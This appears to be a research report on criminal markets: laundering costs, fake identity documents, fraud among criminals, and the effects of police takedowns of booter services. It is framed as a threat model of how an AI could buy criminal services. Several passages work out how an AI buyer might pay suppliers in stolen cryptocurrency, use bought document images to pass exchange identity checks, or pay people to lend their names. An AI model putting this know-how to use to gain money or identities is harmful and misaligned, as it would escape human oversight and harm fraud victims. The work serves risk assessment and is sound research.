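| What the thief starts with | Deductions | What he keeps (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Money in hacked bank accounts | 80% recovered by banks, 10% to mules | 18,000–25,700 in cash |
| Cryptocurrency sent through AudiA6 | 3–10% commission | 90,000–97,000 in cryptocurrency |
| Cryptocurrency sent through AudiA6, then cashed by mules | 3–10% commission, then 10% to mules | 81,000–87,300 in cash |
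| Cryptocurrency sold openly as stolen | 10–20% discount | 80,000–90,000 |
| A ransom, sent through AudiA6 | 20% to the ransomware supplier, then 3–10% commission | 72,000–77,600 in cryptocurrency |

The bank figures depend on five thefts that a journalist chose to write about, and banks may have recovered less in cases that attracted no attention. The cryptocurrency figures overstate what the thief keeps, because they subtract fees but assume that the launderer pays and that no exchange freezes the money. If exchanges froze a tenth of it, the 97,000 dollars in the second row would fall to about 87,000. The mules' 10 per cent comes from American bank fraud, and cashing out cryptocurrency may cost more or less.

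Even so, the gap between a bank theft and a cryptocurrency theft is too large for these assumptions to explain. A bank mule turns a thief's reversible payment into an irreversible one and lends the thief his name. A cryptocurrency thief needs only the name, and one launderer can supply it to many customers.

### Buyers who can spend cryptocurrency

Most human criminals eventually want to pay rent or buy a car, so they need money in a form that ordinary sellers accept. An AI buyer might not need this, because booters and ransomware suppliers take cryptocurrency, and Karnofsky suggested that an AI could also pay for server time with it. If the AI earned its cryptocurrency honestly, it would not need a launderer or a money mule.

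Stolen coins would be less useful. Anyone can trace them on the public ledger, and an exchange may freeze the account of a seller who tries to cash them. A seller could therefore refuse them or charge more. Openly stolen coins trade at a discount of 10 to 20 per cent, which suggests roughly how much more. At that discount, an AI with 100,000 dollars in stolen cryptocurrency could buy services worth 80,000 to 90,000 dollars without recruiting anyone.

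An AI that stole from bank accounts would still need money mules, at least to buy cryptocurrency with the stolen money. Some fraudsters already cash out this way. The Financial Conduct Authority found that fraudsters used cryptocurrency less often than card payments but for larger sums, according to LBC's *Rise in middle-aged money mules*.

An AI would also need ordinary money to lease a building, pay employees or buy from a supplier that accepts only bank transfers. For that it would need a bank account in a person's or company's name, which would require either a willing human or documents good enough to pass the bank's identity check.

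How much the handling of criminal money matters depends on what the AI wants. Florêncio and Herley thought it was good news that hackers had turned from vandalism to theft, because banks have centuries of experience keeping money from thieves. A buyer that only wanted to do damage would not have to get any money out, and would need only enough cryptocurrency to pay its suppliers.

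## What do bought identity documents get past?

An AI that needed a bank account in a person's name could look for identity documents to open it. In September 2018 the consumer technology site Comparitech searched several illicit marketplaces for passports. Sellers asked an average of $14.71 for a scan, $1,478 for a counterfeit booklet and $13,567 for a real one. Buyers wouldn't pay a hundred times as much for a counterfeit booklet if a scan did the same job. A scan may satisfy a website that asks for an uploaded picture, but a border officer wants to hold the passport and may check it with a machine.

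Sellers offer two kinds of "real" passport. Some belong to another person, who has lost, sold or lent them. Others come from a passport office that someone has deceived with a false application.

| Product | Typical price | Check it is meant to meet | What may expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture of a document | 9–15 dollars | An upload to a website | A live look at the customer's face, or a search of records |
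| Physical forgery | About £70 for a driving licence, 1,500 dollars for a passport | A glance | A trained examiner or a chip reader |
| Another person's genuine document | No reliable figure | A chip reader | A careful look at the face, or a report of theft |
| Genuine document obtained by fraud | £15,000–20,000 | A chip reader and a query to the issuer | Fingerprints, or a second look at the application |

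The chip in a modern passport holds the owner's details and photograph, with an electronic signature from the government that issued it. A forger who imitates the printing still cannot produce a valid signature for new details. Checking the issuer's records also shows whether the government has since cancelled the passport.

### Pictures of documents

Yuriy Nazarenko, a Ukrainian, began by editing passport scans by hand. A good one could take him a week, according to Cox (2026), in *The Confessions of an AI Fraud Kingpin*. He then made templates and built a website, OnlyFake, that filled them in with whatever details the customer typed. Later he added AI that generated faces and backgrounds. The price fell to about 15 dollars a picture.

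OnlyFake offered pictures of driving licences from all 50 US states and passports from about 56 other countries, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *Creator Of “OnlyFake” Charged And Pleads Guilty* (2026). Customers could choose a flat scan or what looked like a photograph of the document lying on a table, and buy up to 1,000 at a time. Prosecutors counted at least 10,000 pictures. The true number is probably much higher, because the site's creator, Nazarenko, agreed to forfeit 1.2 million dollars in proceeds. At 15 dollars each, that would be 80,000 pictures, and more if many customers got the bulk discount. In June 2026 a judge sentenced him to the year he had already spent in jail, according to Law360's *'OnlyFake' Website Creator Headed Home After Year In Jail*.

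VerifTools, which police seized in August 2025, sold similar pictures for as little as nine dollars. *U.S. Government Seizes Online Marketplaces Selling Fraudulent Identity Documents* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Mexico, 2025) reports that the FBI linked about 6.4 million dollars to the site. Dutch police put its revenue at 1.3 million euros or more, according to *FBI and Dutch police dismantle VerifTools marketplace for fake IDs* (teiss). At nine dollars each, even the lower figure would pay for more than 100,000 pictures.

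In the best-known test of such pictures, journalists for 404 Media's *Inside the Underground Site Where ‘Neural Networks’ Churn Out Fake IDs* used one from OnlyFake to pass the identity check at OKX, a large cryptocurrency exchange. This single attempt shows that the check could fail, but not how often it did. The FBI also bought licences from VerifTools, which shows that the site delivered them, but not that a bank would have accepted them.

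According to SecurityLab's *Из квартиры дедушки в поле зрения ООН* (2026), a group of UN experts wrote to OnlyFake in February 2024 that North Korean IT workers had used its documents to register under false names on freelance job sites, social networks and payment systems. Nazarenko refused to give the experts the information they wanted, so it is unclear how many of these registrations succeeded.

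A low success rate might not matter much at these prices. If one picture in a hundred got through, each opened account would cost 1,500 dollars in pictures, about as much as a counterfeit passport. But an exchange that learns to recognise one of the site's templates can reject every picture made from it. SecurityLab reports that former OKX employees told Cox the exchange tightened its checks after the journalists' test. Nazarenko, who had better access to false papers than almost anyone, cashed out his earnings through an exchange account in his own name, though he may just have been careless.

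### Forgeries that people can hold

Two men in east London sold fake British driving licences for about 70 pounds and charged extra for holographic stickers and raised text. The National Crime Agency's *Master forgers gave fake identities to the criminal underworld* (2025) estimates that they sold more than 40,000 documents in eight years and made over a million pounds. At 70 pounds each, 40,000 licences would have brought in 2.8 million pounds, so either many customers paid less or the men made much more than investigators could prove.

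The agency says that only a trained eye looking closely could tell the licences from official ones, so they would be good enough for a doorman or a landlord. One customer, a drug trafficker, used his fake document to cross borders in mainland Europe, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds, since travellers there cross many borders without showing any documents. The agency also says that criminals can use such documents to open bank accounts, but it gives no cases or success rate.

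Physical documents make up the smaller part of the online trade. Devlin, Chadwick and colleagues (2024), in *Illuminating the dark web market of fraudulent identity documents and personal information*, examined two anonymous marketplaces, Empire Market and White House Market, in 2020 and 2021. Identity-related goods accounted for 3.4 per cent of listings on the first and 1.9 per cent on the second, and most of these goods were digital. Delivery may be one reason, since a buyer can download a picture at once but has to give the seller an address to receive a plastic card.

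### Someone else's passport

A traveller who uses another person's genuine passport has to look like its owner, but doesn't have to fake the chip or the printing. 5KBW's *Two sentenced for evading immigration controls* (2025), a notice from a barristers' chambers, describes a criminal group that flew to European cities in 2019 and 2020, met asylum seekers who had no right to enter Britain, gave them passports and accompanied them on the flight back. The chambers calls the passports false, but a Telegraph headline called them "lookalike" passports, which suggests that they were genuine passports belonging to people who resembled the travellers.

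The group ran these trips over two years, so some of its customers presumably got through. But those customers paid for an escort to travel with them as well as for the passport. No comparable evidence exists on how customers fare when they buy a lookalike passport and travel alone.

### Genuine passports, false applications

The most expensive product is a genuine passport with the customer's photograph and another person's name. Anthony Beard, a minor fraudster from south London, obtained such passports for about 20 years. He paid people of roughly his customers' age and appearance, often with drink or drug problems, to lend him their identities. He then applied to renew their passports with his customers' photographs. He charged 15,000 to 20,000 pounds for each passport, while the person whose name he used might get as little as 100 pounds, according to the BBC's *Fraudsters jailed for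 selling fake passports to fugitive criminals*.

Most of Beard's known passport applications succeeded. Investigators believe he was responsible for at least 108 passports, with several more applications refused, according to ITV News' *London gang jailed for supplying fake UK passports to 'violent' fugitive criminals* (2023). If "several" means fewer than ten, more than 90 per cent succeeded. But investigators could have missed successful or refused applications, and the BBC gives 108 as the most he may have supplied.

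The passports also got past police checks. Dutch police would stop a British fugitive in Amsterdam, see a valid passport and let him go, then find that they could not trace the man named in it. According to the National Crime Agency's podcast episode *Golden Tickets*, British officers took fingerprint machines to Amsterdam's airport and set up a 24-hour telephone line so that Dutch police could have a name checked while the person was still in front of them. Fingerprints could identify a fugitive even when he carried a valid passport in another name.

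The Passport Office's files also helped expose the fraud. Its staff searched for features that suspicious applications had in common, and found false passports up to seven years old. Beard tended to reuse addresses he knew, so one discovery led to others. He had also telephoned the office to chase applications, and experts matched his voice to the recordings it had kept.

Once police knew a false name, they could ask other countries to look for it, and they caught several fugitives this way. Undercover officers delivered some of the passports themselves, so those customers received a perfect document in a name that police were already watching. The National Crime Agency reports that Beard is serving ten years and two months and his broker, Christopher Zietek, twelve years.

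An issuer can also revoke a document. In a different British fraud, men falsely claimed to be the fathers of children born to Albanian mothers so that the children would get British passports. The authorities revoked the passports of every child whose citizenship application one of the men had supported, according to the CPS, the prosecution service for England and Wales.

Beard's customers found him through Zietek, a gangster they trusted, rather than on a website, which makes the "genuine" documents on open sale look doubtful. Lee and Holt (2020), in *Counterfeit Identity Documents on the Open and Dark Web*, collected 1,648 advertisements from 19 sellers. Documents described as legitimate cost 1,705 dollars on average, and those described as fake cost 742. The first average includes driving licences and identity cards, which may be easier to obtain than passports. Still, a seller who offers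 a genuine passport for a tenth of what Beard charged probably doesn't have one. Other sellers asked prices closer to Beard's. Keesing Technologies' *Cybermarket for forged identity documents* reports a price of 12,000 euros for a British passport that the seller claimed was in the national database.

### Why a document is less than an identity

A driving licence gives a name, a date of birth and a face. A bank can look for other traces of that person, such as a credit history, a registered address or a phone contract, but there are none if OnlyFake invented the person.

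A criminal can avoid this problem by putting a real person's details on the false document. The FBI started investigating VerifTools after discovering a conspiracy to use stolen identity information to get into cryptocurrency accounts. The thieves already had the victims' details and needed only documents to match. But a victim can notice and complain, and an exchange that already has the victim's photograph can compare it with the new one.

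Prices suggest how much these extra checks matter. Comparitech found that passport scans sold for an average of 14.71 dollars in 2018, and for 61.27 dollars when sellers added a selfie, a utility bill or a driving licence. Rolfe, in *The dark web’s discount identity market for bank biometrics*, reports that sellers have more recently offered a scan with a matching selfie from 30 dollars. That is a lowest price and not an average, so it does not prove that prices have fallen. Buying the documents also does not guarantee passing the check.

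Buyers also adapt to a country's rules. Australia uses a 100-point system, in which a customer must present several documents whose points add up to 100. Devlin and colleagues found that packs of documents were among the most popular Australian products and think the points system is probably the reason. A stricter check that only requires more documents may therefore just lead buyers to purchase more of them.

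Bought images are less likely to get past a check that requires a live person. A seller can supply a selfie with the scanned document, but if the bank asks the customer to move in front of a camera or talk to an employee, the buyer needs a person to appear or a convincing fake live video. OnlyFake sold still images, so we can't tell from its record how often generated video would succeed. Even after a customer passes, the bank can monitor how the account is used and close it, as British banks do with mule accounts.

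### A buyer without a face

A picture of a document would suit an AI buyer because the AI could pay in cryptocurrency, receive the file and upload it without meeting anyone. Cox writes that criminals use such pictures to open bank accounts, pass checks at cryptocurrency exchanges and rent safe houses. If an AI needed only an account on a freelance site, or a cryptocurrency account at an exchange with weak checks, it might get one for a few hundred dollars after many failed attempts. It would probably lose the account when the service checked its identity again.

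Plastic cards and printed passports would be of little use to it, because someone who resembles the photograph has to receive the envelope and show the document. That person could then use the false identity for their own purposes.

Beard's business also required work in person. He met donors in cafés, printed photographs at a high-street shop and handled the application forms, leaving his fingerprints on them. He needed each donor to keep cooperating, because an application from the donor within the next ten years could have exposed the fraud. An AI could have written to the donors or made the telephone calls, but it would still have needed someone to do the rest.

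An AI that wanted to lease a building or open a company account would find it simpler to pay a willing person to do it in his own name. Beard's donors lent their names for as little as 100 pounds. Such a person passes a live face check, a fingerprint check and a search of records without any forgery. But he has the legal right to whatever he signs for, so the AI would have to trust him not to keep it.

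## How often are buyers cheated, and what does it cost them?

A criminal who buys from a stranger usually pays before he can tell whether the product is any good, and he can't sue the seller or call the police. *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver* (2009), by the Microsoft researchers Herley and Florêncio, argued that open criminal markets, by which it meant the internet chat channels where people traded stolen card numbers, should fail for this reason. The argument comes from the economist George Akerlof's work on used cars, in which the seller knows whether a car is a "lemon", one with hidden faults, but the buyer does not.

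### Akerlof's result

Suppose a product's quality, *q*, is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Sellers accept any price above *q*, and buyers would pay up to 3*q*/2. If everyone could see the quality, every item could sell at a price between *q* and 3*q*/2, and both sides would gain.

Now suppose that only the seller knows the quality. At a price *p*, anyone whose item has a quality above *p* keeps it. The items on offer therefore range from 0 to *p*, with an average quality of *p*/2. For an average item, buyers will pay

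3/2 × *p*/2 = 3*p*/4

This is less than *p*, whatever the price, so no trade occurs.

Suppose the best item is worth 100 dollars to its owner and the price is 80. The average item on offer is worth 40 dollars to its owner and 60 to a buyer, so buyers offer only 60. At that price the owners of the better items withdraw, the average value to owners falls to 30, and buyers offer 45. Offers keep falling and owners keep withdrawing until nothing is left to sell, even though every item has a buyer who would pay more than its owner wants.

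The result depends on how much more buyers value the goods than sellers do. If buyers valued each item at more than twice its owner's minimum price, an average item would be worth more than *p* to them, and trade would continue. Some criminal goods may meet this condition, such as a bank password that a thief without money mules sells to a gang that has them, so hidden quality won't necessarily destroy a criminal market.

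Herley and Florêncio thought the chat channels fitted Akerlof's model even better than used cars did. A seller could show a screenshot of a bank balance, but anyone can alter a screenshot. He could sell the same password to several people, who would then race to empty the account. If buyers exposed him as a ripper, he could return under a new nickname. On one channel, 22 per cent of the card numbers posted failed a simple arithmetic check that genuine numbers pass. The channel's administrator provided commands for checking cards, but they didn't work as advertised and may have been a way to steal the numbers.

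### The ripper tax

Herley and Florêncio compare cheating to a tax on every purchase. If rippers (sellers who cheat) make a share *r* of all sales, a buyer receives a working item with probability 1 − *r*, and so pays, on average, 1/(1 − *r*) times the asking price for each item that works.

They used card prices to estimate this share. Stolen cards sold for about 3.50 dollars, although the median fraud on a stolen card was 350 dollars. If banks prevented 90 per cent of that fraud, a genuine card would be worth 35 dollars to the buyer. The researchers assumed that buyers wanted to double their money, which means an average return of 7 dollars per card:

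35 × (1 − *r*) = 7, so *r* = 0.8

By this estimate, only 200 of every 1,000 cards sold are genuine. Their sellers receive 700 dollars, and the rippers receive 2,800.

The estimate is fragile because it depends on a guess about how much fraud the banks prevented. If they prevented 95 per cent, *r* would fall to 0.6, and at 98 per cent it would be zero. Low prices may therefore show only that stolen cards are hard to turn into money. The prices also came from advertisements, not from observed sales.

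Their prediction about who pays the tax is easier to test. A buyer who finds an honest seller will go back to him, so experienced criminals should eventually trade with known partners or form gangs. Those who still buy from strangers should mostly be newcomers, who have no partners yet and are easy to cheat. Herley and Florêncio therefore expected a two-tier economy, with most of the profit in the upper tier and most of the cheating in the lower one.

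### A forum that failed and one that worked

Web forums later took over much of this trade. Unlike chat channels, they keep a record of what each member has said and done, which might help buyers identify rippers. In *Then and Now*, Allodi, Corradin and Massacci compared two such forums to see whether these records helped.

The first was Carders.de, a mainly German-language forum for stolen cards and other illegal goods, whose database leaked in 2010. Members gave each other reputation points, and a more selective trading section was supposed to admit only members with 150 posts and four months' membership. Nobody enforced these requirements, and most people in the section had entered before meeting them. Banned users had higher reputations, on average, than those in good standing.

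Buyers on Carders.de apparently could not recognise a ripper, since the 205 known rippers received about as many unsolicited trade offers per person as the 2,468 ordinary users. The comparison is imperfect because uncaught rippers count as ordinary users. But people kept trading, contrary to the simplest version of Akerlof's model. In a random sample of 50 private conversations, 27 ended in an agreement, though the messages don't establish how many of those buyers received what they paid for.

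The second forum was a Russian-language market for attack tools. New members had to prove they owned accounts on other criminal forums. Only members with more than 30 posts could award reputation points, at most five a day, which made it harder to inflate a friend's score or ruin a competitor's. On this forum, higher-ranked members had higher reputation scores, and scammers had lower scores than ordinary users.

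The forum also held trials, in which the buyer had to supply evidence such as chat logs and payment records and the accused seller had seven days to reply. The administrators banned one seller who ignored a $390 claim and another who fought a $2,800 claim for 29 days. They acquitted a third, who showed that a $1,400 payment had arrived while his internet connection was down and that he had never collected it.

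Allodi and colleagues regard the second forum as a mature, working market. Their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence against Carders.de, because they could not read the second forum's private messages and describe only three trials. They can't say how often its members cheated each other, but they do show that a ripper there had something to lose, since he could not easily rejoin under a new name.

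*Where is Dmitry going?* (2024) summarises earlier research by Campobasso and colleagues on more than 20 forums. Criminals who sold the most damaging products tended to choose forums that vetted sellers or separated members into groups, and where the administrators did not trade. This also supports the idea of two tiers. However, the upper tier seems to include forums where strangers can trade once both have been admitted, as well as the gangs and alliances that Herley and Florêncio expected.

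### Can ratings and escrow keep a market going?

Criminal markets have lasted much longer than the simplest lemons model predicts. The eight anonymous marketplaces in *Plug and Prey?* recorded more than half a million sales over six years. Genesis Market, a site for stolen login data, made about $8 million in roughly five years, according to *Understanding and Characterizing the Cybercriminal Ecosystem Enabling Attack Innovation at Scale*.

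A laboratory experiment helps explain how trade can survive when sellers are free to cheat. For *How to Disrupt a Market*, Gallo, Heath and colleagues (2026) recruited 392 people online and put them in markets of three sellers and four buyers. Over 20 rounds, sellers could advertise better goods than they had made, or goods they had not made at all. Buyers saw each seller's past ratings before choosing, and rated the seller after finding out what they had bought.

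Buyers kept trading under these conditions. In some of the markets, the researchers made each delivery fail with a probability of 20 per cent and did not tell buyers when a failure was not the seller's fault. Trade became 70 per cent less efficient, so participants achieved a much smaller share of the possible gains, and the number of goods sold fell by 18 per cent. The largest seller's share of the market was 59 per cent, compared with 41 per cent in the undisturbed markets. A seller with two sales in a round had only a 4 per cent chance of failing to deliver both, so bad luck was less likely to ruin his reputation.

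In other markets, the researchers replaced a fifth of the ratings with random ones, which made no measurable difference. Buyers tended to return to the seller they had used in the previous round, so they may have relied on their own experience rather than the ratings. The participants were volunteers playing for points, and real criminals have more ways to cheat. But the experiment supports Herley and Florêncio's view that repeat dealing matters a great deal. If so, a newcomer with only ratings to go on is at a disadvantage even when most ratings are honest.

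Escrow gives a newcomer some protection, especially when he can check the goods quickly. A buyer of a password list can try a few before releasing the money, but may not discover for weeks that the seller has sold the same list to others. The guarantor who holds the money can also be a fraud.

Some forums require sellers to leave a deposit, which they risk losing if they cheat. This deters a seller only if the deposit is larger than what he expects to steal before being caught. Jeannot and colleagues studied services that disguise malware on a forum that had deposits, escrow and guarantors. Even so, experienced members estimated that most sellers of these services were scammers or did poor work. Some of those members may have wanted to discredit competitors. Their estimate also counts sellers rather than sales, so if customers avoid the bad sellers, a much smaller share of purchases will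 go wrong.

### Losses in forum arbitration

Forum trials record what some buyers lost. *The scammers who scam scammers on cybercrime forums*, Wixey's report for the security company Sophos, collects complaints from three forums over about 12 months in 2021 and 2022. In the table, forums A and B are Russian-language, and forum C is an English-language forum that opened only in April 2022.

| Forum | Claims | Total claimed (dollars) | Median claim (dollars) | Largest claim (dollars) |
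|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, open claims | 211 | 1,021,998 | 600 | 160,000 |
| A, confirmed scams | 236 | 863,324 | 500 | 150,000 |
| B | 120 | 509,901 | 500 | 160,000 |
| C | 21 | 143,722 | 200 | 134,000 |

The claims add up to about 2.5 million dollars, an average of 4,300 dollars each. A few very large claims make up much of the total, and the typical buyer lost a few hundred dollars. One claim made up 93 per cent of the total on Forum C.

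These totals could be too high, because some members invent or exaggerate claims, and moderators later banned some of the supposed victims for scamming. They could also be too low, because they leave out complaints that named no amount and losses that buyers never reported. More importantly, nobody knows how much members spent on successful purchases. A loss of 2.5 million dollars would be much more serious in a trade worth 5 million than in one worth 100 million.

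Forum A had nearly four times as many claims as Forum B, with only about twice as many members, even though the two-tier theory would predict less cheating on a relatively exclusive forum. Its members may have traded more or been quicker to complain. Forum A may also have attracted rippers, since buyers are less careful in a place they trust.

Experienced criminals lost money too. A well-known group of card thieves paid $2,000 for a software vulnerability that turned out to be fake. Someone also built 20 imitation criminal marketplaces, each with a $100 "activation fee" for new users.

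Buyers who win their cases rarely get their money back. Wixey found that the accused usually disputed the claim or did not reply, and that the most common penalty was a ban. Some banned scammers paid for a new account and started again. In one case a moderator ordered a seller to repay half the money, and in another an administrator gave the victim 200 dollars of his own money. Some victims take revenge instead. The Record's *On hacking forums, even the scammers aren't safe* reports that one victim published the names, addresses and telephone numbers of an alleged scammer and that person's mother.

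### Phishing kits that steal for their authors

Arbitration covers only the cheating that buyers notice. A phishing kit is a ready-made copy of a bank's or other company's website that sends whatever victims type to the criminal who installed it. Some kits also secretly send the stolen information to someone else, usually the kit's author.

In 2008 Cova, Kruegel and Vigna, in *There is No Free Phish*, collected more than 500 phishing kits and entered fake customer details to see where they were sent. Of 353 working kits from download sites, 129 (37 per cent) sent the details to a hidden recipient. The researchers found the same in 61 of 150 kits (41 per cent) taken from active phishing sites, which suggests that many users had not noticed. The security company Imperva later found hidden recipients in about a quarter of roughly 1,000 kits, according to SC Magazine's *Study*.

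The criminals who installed these kits still received the passwords, so the product seemed to work, but they had to compete with the kits' author to use them. Netcraft's *Hidden Email Addresses in Phishing Kits* gives the example of a thousand criminals who each set up a kit ten times and catch 100 victims each time. Each criminal gets a thousand sets of passwords, and the author gets a million without attacking anyone himself.

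The kits that Cova and colleagues took from download sites were free, and SC Magazine reports that kit writers had begun to give kits away in order to cheat the people who used them. We can't assume that sellers of paid kits cheat their buyers as often, since they already earn money from each copy. But Herley and Florêncio cite earlier studies that found hidden recipients in paid kits too. An unskilled buyer would struggle to detect them, because he would have to read the kit's code, and he bought the kit to avoid writing code himself.

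### BlackCat and the 22-million-dollar ransom

Skilled criminals with established partners can also lose a great deal. BlackCat supplied ransomware to affiliates and collected the ransoms itself. On 1 March 2024, a cryptocurrency address linked to the group received about 22 million dollars, apparently from the American company Change Healthcare. Two days later, an affiliate complained on a criminal forum that BlackCat had suspended his account and kept his share, according to Krebs on Security (2024). Affiliates usually received between 60 and 90 per cent of a ransom, so he may have lost between 13 and 20 million dollars.

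BlackCat then announced that it was closing, blamed the authorities and claimed to have found a buyer for its program. Its website displayed an FBI seizure notice, but several researchers concluded that someone had copied the notice from an earlier police operation. Fabian Wosar of the security company Emsisoft called the closure an exit scam that cheated many affiliates at once. Change Healthcare would not say whether it had paid, and the main account of the dispute comes from the affiliate himself.

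A reputation protects customers only while the seller expects enough future business to make honesty worthwhile. If BlackCat was due 10 per cent of the ransom, it would have kept 2.2 million dollars after paying the affiliate, and it gained another 19.8 million by cheating him. To earn that extra amount honestly, it would have needed nine more ransoms of the same size. Police had infiltrated the group in December 2023, so its operators had reason to doubt that it would last that long.

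Exit scams are common in black markets but less so among Russian ransomware groups, according to a researcher at the security company Black Kite quoted in Dark Reading's *BlackCat Goes Dark Again, Reportedly Rips Off Change Healthcare Ransom*. LockBit's affiliates were better protected against exit scams because they collected the ransoms themselves.

Cheating among criminals doesn't necessarily help their victims. Change Healthcare had apparently paid to keep its stolen data private, but the affiliate said he still had it. He could use it to demand a second ransom, and being cheated had given him a reason to publish it.

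### Murder-for-hire sites

Some services never deliver anything. In 2016 a Nevada woman sent 12 bitcoin, then worth about $5,000, to a site called Besa Mafia to have her ex-husband killed. She corresponded with the site's administrator for months and told him where to find her ex-husband. The site was a scam and did not refund her, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of California, in *Nevada Woman Sentenced to 5 Years Prison for Hiring Hitman* (2023).

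The operation behind Besa Mafia continued for years under other names. Vice's *The Alleged Scammers Behind the Most Notorious Murder for Hire Site* reports that it typically charged between 5,000 and 20,000 dollars and received thousands of orders, and that Romanian police arrested five men suspected of running it. Cybercrime Magazine's *How a British journalist exposed a hitman-for-hire website* (2025) cites an estimate that one such site took more than 400,000 pounds for orders on about 175 people. That is about 2,300 pounds for each intended victim. The journalist Carl Miller's *The Criminal Internet* reports that an investigation he took part in led to 34 arrests and 28 convictions.

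The murder-for-hire sites earned money for years without killing anyone, so sales don't prove that a service works. The sites could keep selling because almost every customer was new. A person who wants someone dead is unlikely to have hired a killer before or to know anyone who can recommend one. He can't tell whether a delay means that the killer is waiting for a good moment or doesn't exist, and he can't complain in public without confessing to a serious crime.

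A booter's customers are much better protected against fraud. They can check within minutes whether the target is offline, and an operator who delivers nothing loses the income from renewals. The risk of fraud therefore depends heavily on how quickly buyers can check what they bought and whether the seller wants repeat business.

### What it costs to try again

Most serious crimes need more than one purchase, so the chance of being cheated adds up. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a project needs five services and each delivers 70 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all five work at the first attempt is

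0.7^5 ≈ 0.17

or 17 per cent. But a buyer who can see that a service has failed can simply order it again from someone else. He needs an average of 1/0.7, or about 1.43, purchases to get one that works. The whole project takes about 7.1 purchases instead of five and costs 43 per cent more. A buyer with enough money and patience would eventually get everything he needed.

The 70 per cent figure is too high for the email-hacking services in *Hack for Hire* and probably too low for well-reviewed booters. The calculation also assumes that failures are visible and harmless. If they are hidden or harmful, the buyer's prospects are much worse.

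| Condition | Chance that each service works | Chance that all five work |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt at each service | 70% | 17% |
| Unlimited attempts, visible and harmless failures | 100% | 100% |
| Time for two attempts at each | 91% | 62% |
| Unlimited attempts, but half of all failures hidden | 82% | 38% |
| Unlimited attempts, but 5% of purchases end in betrayal | 93% | 71% |

The third row describes a buyer with a deadline. Two attempts at each service raise his chance of completing the project from 17 to 62 per cent, and a third would raise it to 87 per cent. But if each seller takes a month to fail, he may not have time for a third attempt, so a seller who keeps promising to deliver tomorrow can do more damage than one who disappears immediately.

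In the fourth row, 15 per cent of purchases fail visibly and another 15 per cent only appear to work, such as a phishing kit that secretly sends stolen data to someone else. The buyer replaces the first group but accepts the second. About 82 per cent of the services he accepts (70 of every 85) are sound, so the chance that all five are sound is only 38 per cent. Spending more doesn't improve that chance unless some of the money goes to testing.

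The fifth row covers sellers who turn on the buyer, for instance by blackmailing him or giving his messages to the police. If 70 per cent of purchases succeed, 25 per cent fail harmlessly and 5 per cent end in betrayal, the buyer has a 29 per cent chance of being betrayed before he has all five services. Trying again raises the risk because each new seller could also betray him.

A failure can also make earlier purchases useless. Suppose the buyer needs the five services in sequence and has to start again whenever one fails, perhaps because his disguised malware has expired or the victim has noticed something. He would need about 16.5 purchases on average, instead of the five he would need if everything worked. He can reduce this number by buying the least reliable service first, so that fewer purchases are wasted if it fails.

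Failures may not be independent, either. If the buyer orders all five services through one market and its operators run off with the money in escrow, he loses every open order. He could use several markets, but he would have to build a reputation on each.

Buyers who return to sellers they know can avoid some of these costs. If the 30 per cent failure rate comes from dishonest sellers, and honest ones always deliver, a newcomer needs 7.1 purchases on average for his first project but only five for his next. At the 80 per cent ripper rate that Herley and Florêncio estimated for stolen cards, he would need 25 for the first and still five for the next. They expected established criminals to have this advantage. It lasts only as long as the sellers stay in business and stay honest, and BlackCat had presumably paid its affiliates before it took one affiliate's share of the ransom.

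## What do police takedowns do to buyers?

Police can shut down even an honest seller. His customers then lose the service and may lose money they paid in advance, and his records may lead police to them. The most detailed evidence is about booters, because police worked with researchers who measured the effects of two large takedowns.

### Sixty-two seized addresses

On 14 December 2022 the FBI, working with British and Dutch police, seized 49 web addresses belonging to 48 booters, about half of those then operating. On 5 May 2023 police seized another 13 addresses belonging to 11 booters. *Assessing the Aftermath* measured the results. Before the seizures, its researchers had tested and ranked the known booters every week so that police could target the largest.

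Of the 48 booters seized in December, 23 never returned. The other 25 came back after a median of 19 hours. All 11 booters seized in May returned, after a median of 42 hours, and nine of them had already recovered from the December seizure.

Operators could return so quickly because most of what police had taken was their web addresses. They could buy a new one, often the old name with a different ending, and some kept spares ready. The median time between registering a new address and having a working site was eight hours after the December seizures and two hours in May. Most of the delay in May therefore probably came before operators bought an address, and some operators may have been waiting to see what police would do next.

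### Counting visitors and attacks

Anyone who tried to visit a seized booter reached a warning page, which the researchers hosted and could monitor. They used traffic estimates from the web analytics company Similarweb for other booters. The booters that returned attracted 80 to 90 per cent fewer visits than before the seizures.

To find out whether attacks had also fallen, the researchers compared four sources. Two were Hopscotch and AmpPot, networks of decoy machines that imitate the badly configured computers booters use to enlarge their attacks. The third was alerts from customers of the security company Netscout, and the fourth was the running count of their own attacks that about three quarters of booters displayed.

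| Source | Weekly attacks before December seizures | Weekly attacks after | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch | 45,000 | 25,000 | −39% |
| AmpPot | 80,000 | 40,000 | −43% |
| Netscout (UDP attacks) | 100,000 | 70,000 | −16% |
| Booters' own counts | 55 million | 45 million | −13% |

UDP is the internet protocol that most booter attacks exploit. The last column comes from the researchers' statistical model, which adjusts for seasons and longer trends. Its estimates are on a logarithmic scale, so −0.4991 for Hopscotch means attacks fell to e^−0.4991, or 61 per cent, of the number expected without the seizures.

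*Assessing the Aftermath* puts the fall in attacks at 20 to 40 per cent, but the estimates are imprecise. For Hopscotch, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 3 to 62 per cent. Attacks also often fall around Christmas. In December 2021, when there was no comparable takedown, the same model gives drops of 37 per cent in Hopscotch and 18 per cent in Netscout's UDP attacks, about as large as those a year later. The other two sources show no significant fall that Christmas, so the seizures probably had some effect, but the researchers treat their figure as an upper limit.

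The fall lasted at most about six weeks, and Hopscotch then recorded more attacks than before. The May seizures had no significant effect in any of the four sources.

### Why attacks recovered and visitors did not

Attacks recovered even though the seized booters lost most of their visitors, so other sellers must have taken over much of the business. The two largest booters, which accounted for more than half of self-reported attacks, survived both rounds of seizures but did not grow much faster than before. Most of the recovery came from what *Taking Down Booters*, a Light Blue Touchpaper summary of the same research, calls "a scattering of smaller services".

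A new booter is easy to set up because it doesn't need its own attack servers. Large booters sell capacity to smaller ones, which pass on their customers' orders automatically. A newcomer can also buy the software. One operator who quit after the December seizures advertised his source code for sale three months later.

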